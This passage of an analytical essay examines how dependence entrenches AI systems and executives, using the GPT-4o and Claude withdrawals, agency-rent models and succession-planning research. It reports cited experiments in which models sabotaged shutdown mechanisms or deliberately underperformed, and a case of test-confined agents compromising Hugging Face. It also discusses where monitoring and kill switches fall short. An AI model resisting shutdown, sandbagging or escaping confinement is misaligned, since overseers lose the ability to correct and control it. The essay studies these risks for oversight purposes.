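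After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, software developers could still use a version of it through the API. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes API access as ending too, but OpenAI's announcement said that nothing in the API would change for the time being. Wu reports that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT but kept a fixed version from November 2024, which probably explains the discrepancy. The remaining version was not quite the same as the one ChatGPT's users had known.

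OpenAI also lets businesses and universities whose work depends on older models turn on access to some of them for a limited period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. When the company retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, business customers kept it for six more days (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The extra time helps customers rebuild what they need, but it doesn't restore a companion that a user has lost.

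GPT-4o's reprieve was passive entrenchment, since users campaigned for it and there is no sign that the model aimed for it. It is less clear how users became attached to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional sensitivity can lead users to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o, in April 2025, because it made the model too flattering. If training rewarded answers that people liked, it may have unintentionally strengthened the attachment that later made GPT-4o hard to retire.

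### Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, on the US government's order, is a weaker test. As Masnick (2026) notes, Anthropic had only just released Fable 5, so customers had little time to build anything around it and could return to their previous models. Organisations that had worked with an earlier version of Mythos since the spring may have had more to lose. Nobody appears to have published evidence of what either group lost.

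### What the withdrawals have in common

| System withdrawn | Time taken | What took over | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude at the Pentagon | 220 days | ChatGPT, Grok and other models | Certification, rebuilding software, war, hope of a settlement |
| Claude at the Treasury | Apparently a matter of days | Codex and Gemini | None reported |
| Claude in StateChat | Not reported | Other models already in the chatbot | None reported |
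| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 190 days after the first attempt | Newer OpenAI models | Users' protests |
| Claude Fable 5 | No phase-out | Earlier models | None reported |

Dependence delayed the removal of Claude from the Pentagon and of GPT-4o from ChatGPT but did not prevent either, and a substitute was available in every case. The best evidence that dependence caused delay comes from the differences between agencies. All the agencies faced the same order and the same chance that it would be reversed, and the one that had built the most on Claude appears to have taken the longest to remove it.

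These removals also had unusually strong backing. Hegseth and the president had publicly committed to getting rid of Claude, and the department still needed seven months. A company that is only mildly dissatisfied with its AI system has much less reason to pay for recertification and rebuilt software, so the same dependence could keep the system in place indefinitely. The table leaves out removals that nobody attempted, so it is biased towards systems that people were able to remove.

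In each of these cases, one supplier or version replaced another. None shows what happens when an organisation stops using AI in a role altogether, which should be the hardest kind of removal. The closest case was at the Pentagon, where an official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former work, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. The official thought the change wasteful, but the staff, who had used Claude for two years at most, still knew how to do the work.

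## What each route puts at risk and which remedies fit it

An entrenched incumbent can get worse, or more expensive, without losing its position. In the example used earlier, switching to a better rival would gain the owners 40 over five years but cost them 60. The incumbent therefore has a margin of 20:

$$M = C - T\,(r - i)$$

Here $C$ is the replacement cost and $T\,(r - i)$ is the gain over $T$ years from switching. An executive can turn this margin into pay or freedom of action. An AI system with no ambition does not exploit the margin, but its supplier can use it to raise prices. The margin can also let a fault in the system persist.

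### What an executive can extract

Economists use the term "agency rent" for what an agent can extract because the agent is hard to monitor or replace. The executive in the example could ask for 3 more a year, or 15 in total, or spend the same amount on pet projects, and the owners would still do better to accept this than to replace the executive.

Executives can increase their rents by choosing work that is hard to follow. *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (Biais and Landier, 2020) models managers who prefer complex tasks because these bring larger rents, though the tasks may also be more productive. Competition from older managers with simpler skills only partly restrains younger ones, because deferred rewards motivate young managers better than those close to retirement. Each generation can therefore choose more complex work than the one before, and rents gradually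 rise.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will extract large rents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI would pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, instead of what people really want, and that some systems would seek influence until people lost control. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, took this as a prediction of enormous agency rents and objected that research on agency doesn't support it. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and their models still produce only modest rents. Hanson suspects that even a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off with cleverer advisers. He expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people would still come out ahead.

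Christiano has replied that ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could accumulate them and later use them against people. Most of the economic models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they are a poor guide to a system that finds a harmful option nobody had thought of.

The agent's intelligence matters less for entrenchment than some other factors on Hanson's list. He notes that agency problems get worse when agents are more unusual and when nobody can see what they do. Dependence makes an incumbent unusual because nobody else can readily do its job. The research Hanson cites therefore gives some reason to expect an entrenched agent to extract larger rents, however intelligent it is. But AI systems are easy to copy and rival suppliers are close in ability, which should keep rents low wherever customers can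 still switch.

### What a system costs when it wants nothing

An agent extracts a rent only if it asks for something and has a use for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the classic theory of agency costs, which are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the principal's wishes. An AI agent has no interests of its own, so it has no motive to slack or build an empire, and incentive pay has no effect on it. It can still make decisions its principal wouldn't want, for example by relying on a seller's web page the principal would have distrusted.

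Correction can be delayed even if nobody wants it to be. Suppose a fault makes the AI system in the example worse by 3 a year. The gain from replacing it rises from 40 to 55, which is still less than the 60 needed to justify switching, so the company keeps the faulty system and loses 15 over five years. Nobody receives that 15. Hanson calls this kind of loss "agency failure", where the principal gets less of what it wants even if the agent gains nothing. If the fault made the system worse by 5 a year, the gain from replacing it would be 65 and the company would switch.

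Other parties can profit from a system that wants nothing. Its supplier can raise the price by up to 20 over the five years before the customer would do better to leave. People who depend on the system can lobby to keep it, as GPT-4o's users did. Sellers may profit too. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers AI shopping agents that know their users' finances, and makes no assumption that these agents have intentions. It describes an agent as working against its user if the prices $p$ of the products it recommends depend on the user's wealth:

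$$\mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{rich user}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{poor user}\,]$$

The definition covers agents that do this even when the user has told them not to. A rich user would then pay more and a seller would gain, although the agent was not trying to help either. If the user has come to rely on the agent for every purchase, the overcharging can go on for years.

Unlike its system, a supplier responds to incentives. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) warns that billing by the amount of computation gives the supplier of an AI agent the wrong incentives, and models a contract that pays the supplier a share of the value produced. Suppose a cheap model costs the supplier 1 to run and produces work worth 10, while a better one costs 4 and produces work worth 18. The better model produces 8 more in value and costs 3 more, so the supplier uses it only if the supplier's share is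 above 37.5 per cent. A customer that pays 10 per cent gets the cheap model and keeps 9, while one that pays 38 per cent gets the better model and keeps about 11. But an entrenched supplier may refuse such a contract.

### Who might inherit the position

Some people who write about AI safety worry that people might grow dependent on systems that do not seek power, and that a later version with its own aims, or an intruder, might then take over everything those systems control. Neither would have to earn people's trust, because the earlier systems would already have it.

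A new chief executive can inherit a poison pill but not customers' personal trust in the previous chief executive. Dependence on an AI system, by contrast, rests on its accounts, its connections to other software and the staff's habit of accepting its work, all of which usually stay in place when the supplier installs a new version. An improved model does not automatically lose the existing permissions, although Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it does not automatically acquire broader ones.

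For the worry to come true, three conditions would have to hold:

1. The newcomer receives the old permissions without anybody deciding again whether to grant them.
2. It has aims that the position serves, and it acts on them.
3. The organisation doesn't remove it in time, because nobody notices or because the organisation can't manage without the work.

The first condition is easy to meet, since any automatic update that leaves the permissions alone will do it.

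It is uncertain whether a later version of an AI system would exploit a position it had inherited, because having goals isn't enough to make a system seek or keep power. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. In a different benchmark, built from realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown in about 16 per cent of cases. These experiments show that some models will act against a shutdown, but not that a model would exploit an inherited position.

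Human intruders can have such aims. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, the devices that bring it to a safe state in an emergency. Perez reports that they discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The attackers didn't need to earn the operators' trust, because the plant already relied on the controllers.

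Dependence matters most for the third condition. If a new version openly misbehaves, the organisation can often go back to the old one, which still does the job as well as before. Going back won't work if the supplier has withdrawn the old version, if the intruder controls the accounts rather than the model, or if both versions have the same weakness. The organisation also won't go back if the misuse stays hidden.

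An intruder may also be an AI system. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from. Because the attack came from outside, Hugging Face could presumably stop it without giving up anything it relied on. An organisation whose own scheduling or payment system had been taken over would face a harder choice, since stopping the intruder might mean shutting that system down.

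The inheritance worry is realistic for human intruders and more speculative for later versions of a model. Organisations can reduce both risks by treating a new version like a new employee and granting its permissions again, a few at a time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, broader permissions save the principal time on checking but let more actions go wrong. Narrower permissions therefore mean some extra checking after each update.

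### Why testing the system misses passive entrenchment

Developers can test for active resistance by giving a system a chance to avoid removal and seeing whether it does. In the trials that Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to carry more weight. Such a result would show a developer that a firm instruction may not be enough. But a model that passes may still resist later if it recognised the test, and some models can deliberately perform badly when doing so benefits them.

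Testing an AI system's behaviour can't detect passive entrenchment, which lies in the relation between the system and the people who use it. Suppose two hospitals use identical copies of a system. The first has ten endoscopists who regularly work without it, and the second has none. Both copies would give a tester the same answers, but returning the work to people would cost the first hospital 20 and the second 120.

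Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evaluators should examine the whole system as an organisation uses it, including its tools, users and permissions. This would reveal how many other programs rely on the AI, but it only examines what happens while the system is running. A hospital that wants to know how much it depends on the system has to see what happens without it, for example by switching it off for a day.

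Monitoring a system while it runs has the same limit. Perez describes a monitor that detected most violations by drifting agents three or four steps in advance. But an assistant that takes on invoices, then deliveries, then contracts because the staff ask it to commits no violation for the monitor to detect.

### Matching remedies to routes

Remedies for active entrenchment remove barriers that work through rules or votes, while remedies for passive entrenchment lower the replacement cost.

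| Remedy | What it makes easier | What can still block removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electing every director each year | Replacing the whole board at one meeting | Customers who trust only the chief executive |
| Repealing takeover defences | Buying the company against the board's wishes | Knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Controls that an AI system can't alter | Stopping a system that resists | Staff who can't do its work |
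| Named successor or trained deputy | Handing over an executive's job | A board that refuses to dismiss |
| Compulsory leave | Finding out what only one person can do | A founder's extra votes |
| Second supplier | Moving to another AI system | A fault that both suppliers' systems share |
| Retained skills | Returning work to people | A contract that the customer can't end |
| Rehearsed exit | Finding forgotten connections before a real removal | Managers who decide not to remove the system |

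Suppose shareholders win yearly elections for every director and repeal the poison pill. The chief executive has no allies on the new board, but the company depends on the executive so much that replacing them would still cost 50, and a successor would bring only 40. The directors can now dismiss the executive at any time, but they decide against it. Losing formal protection may even encourage an executive to make the company more dependent on them.

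The reverse can happen at a company whose founder holds 100 of its 190 votes. Training a deputy cuts the replacement cost from 60 to 25, so the other shareholders would gain 15 from replacing the founder. They can't do so, because the founder chooses the directors. The deputy is useful only if the founder falls ill or decides to leave.

AI systems need the same pairing. A model only produces output, which an ordinary program turns into actions using accounts and passwords. Perez notes that people can therefore halt the system by revoking its access, whatever the model produces. This works well against active resistance, provided the model can't reach the controls. A hospital could cut off its AI this way in a second, but if its staff need 26 weeks to recover their skills, the hospital still has a reason to leave a faulty system running.

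Legal reform has a similar limit. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. New laws can supply the legal and institutional elements and better switches can supply the technical ones, but neither provides people to do the work afterwards.

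### Whether succession planning works

The best evidence on remedies for passive entrenchment concerns succession plans for chief executives. In *CEO Succession Roulette*, Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022) studied more than 3,000 American public companies that changed executives between 1994 and 2010. Only 12.9 per cent of chief executive changes followed a plan the company had disclosed at least a year earlier. Companies with plans were about 7.1 per cent less likely to appoint an interim chief executive, and lost fewer other senior managers after the change. Their share prices were steadier in the successor's first year.

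Boards with succession plans responded more strongly to poor results, as expected if a plan makes an executive easier to replace. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission required better disclosure of performance measures in 2006, boards without plans began responding more strongly to poor results, while the response of boards with plans did not change significantly. Cvijanović and colleagues infer that boards with plans were already more prepared to act.

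However, forced departures were 6.6 per cent less likely at companies with plans. The two findings are compatible if a planned handover lets a weak executive leave before a crisis, so that the departure looks voluntary, or if planning produces better appointments. The new chief executives did stay longer, which the researchers take as a sign of a better match, but a longer stay on its own could equally indicate entrenchment.

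Executives at companies with plans may have been easier to remove even without those plans. Cvijanović and colleagues expect entrenched managers and less independent boards to oppose planning. They compared companies with similar recorded characteristics, which reduces this problem but can't account for an executive's unrecorded influence. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that planning weakens passive entrenchment, but they don't prove it.

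Few boards plan for CEO succession, which is odd if planning helps. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (2024) reports no significant fall in company performance when firms adopted plans or in the years after. It suggests that the burden falls on directors, who must spend time finding candidates and may offend a chief executive who sees the plan as a sign of mistrust. But the burden on companies may be too small to show up in their results, and the firms that adopted plans may be those for which planning was a small burden.

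Hambrick and Lee (2025), in *A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment*, treat planning as an investment with certain costs and uncertain results, which a sensible board may reject. Suppose training a deputy costs 10 and lowers the replacement cost from 60 to 25. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the owners will want a change worth 40, the deputy lets them gain 15 in that case, for an expected benefit of 6, which is less than the cost of training. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the executive dies or leaves without warning, the deputy would then save 35, which adds 7 to the expected benefit and makes the training worthwhile. A board that thinks only about dismissal will therefore plan too little.

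Investors seem to value succession plans, though not everywhere. Cvijanović and colleagues found that share prices rose on average when a company first disclosed one, but *Does CEO Succession Planning Disclosure Create Shareholder Value?* describes the circumstantial evidence as mixed.

### Exit plans, switching rights and practice

The European Union has made some remedies for dependence on suppliers compulsory. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategy must identify alternatives and set out how the firm would move to another supplier or bring the work in-house, and the firm must test and review it. The law does not require that people be able to do the work, so a bank could comply by planning to replace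 one AI system with another.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch suppliers, and probably covers many AI systems that suppliers run in the cloud. As adopted, it limits the notice period to two months and normally gives the supplier 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. From January 2027 suppliers cannot charge for the switch itself, but they can still penalize customers for ending a fixed contract early. They might also recover the lost fees by raising prices for everyone.

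It is too early to tell how either law affects dependence, and the Data Act's effect on AI is likely to be limited. Customers can take their data when they switch suppliers, but they can't take the model, because the supplier doesn't have to hand over its trade secrets. The Pentagon's delay came partly from rebuilding and certifying software, and a right to export data would not have shortened that work.

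A plan also fails if nobody uses it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time, according to figures Perez cites. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another passenger in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign was inexpensive, though publicity about the death may have helped more.

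An organisation gives up more when it practises without an AI system, because it loses the system's benefits during the practice. In the review of 44 colonoscopy trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. A hospital that switched the AI off on one day in twenty would lower its overall rate by a twentieth of that, or 0.4 percentage points, so doctors would miss adenomas in about 4 more patients out of every 1,000. The hospital could avoid much of this harm by having doctors search without the AI first and then switch it on for a second look, but each examination would take longer.
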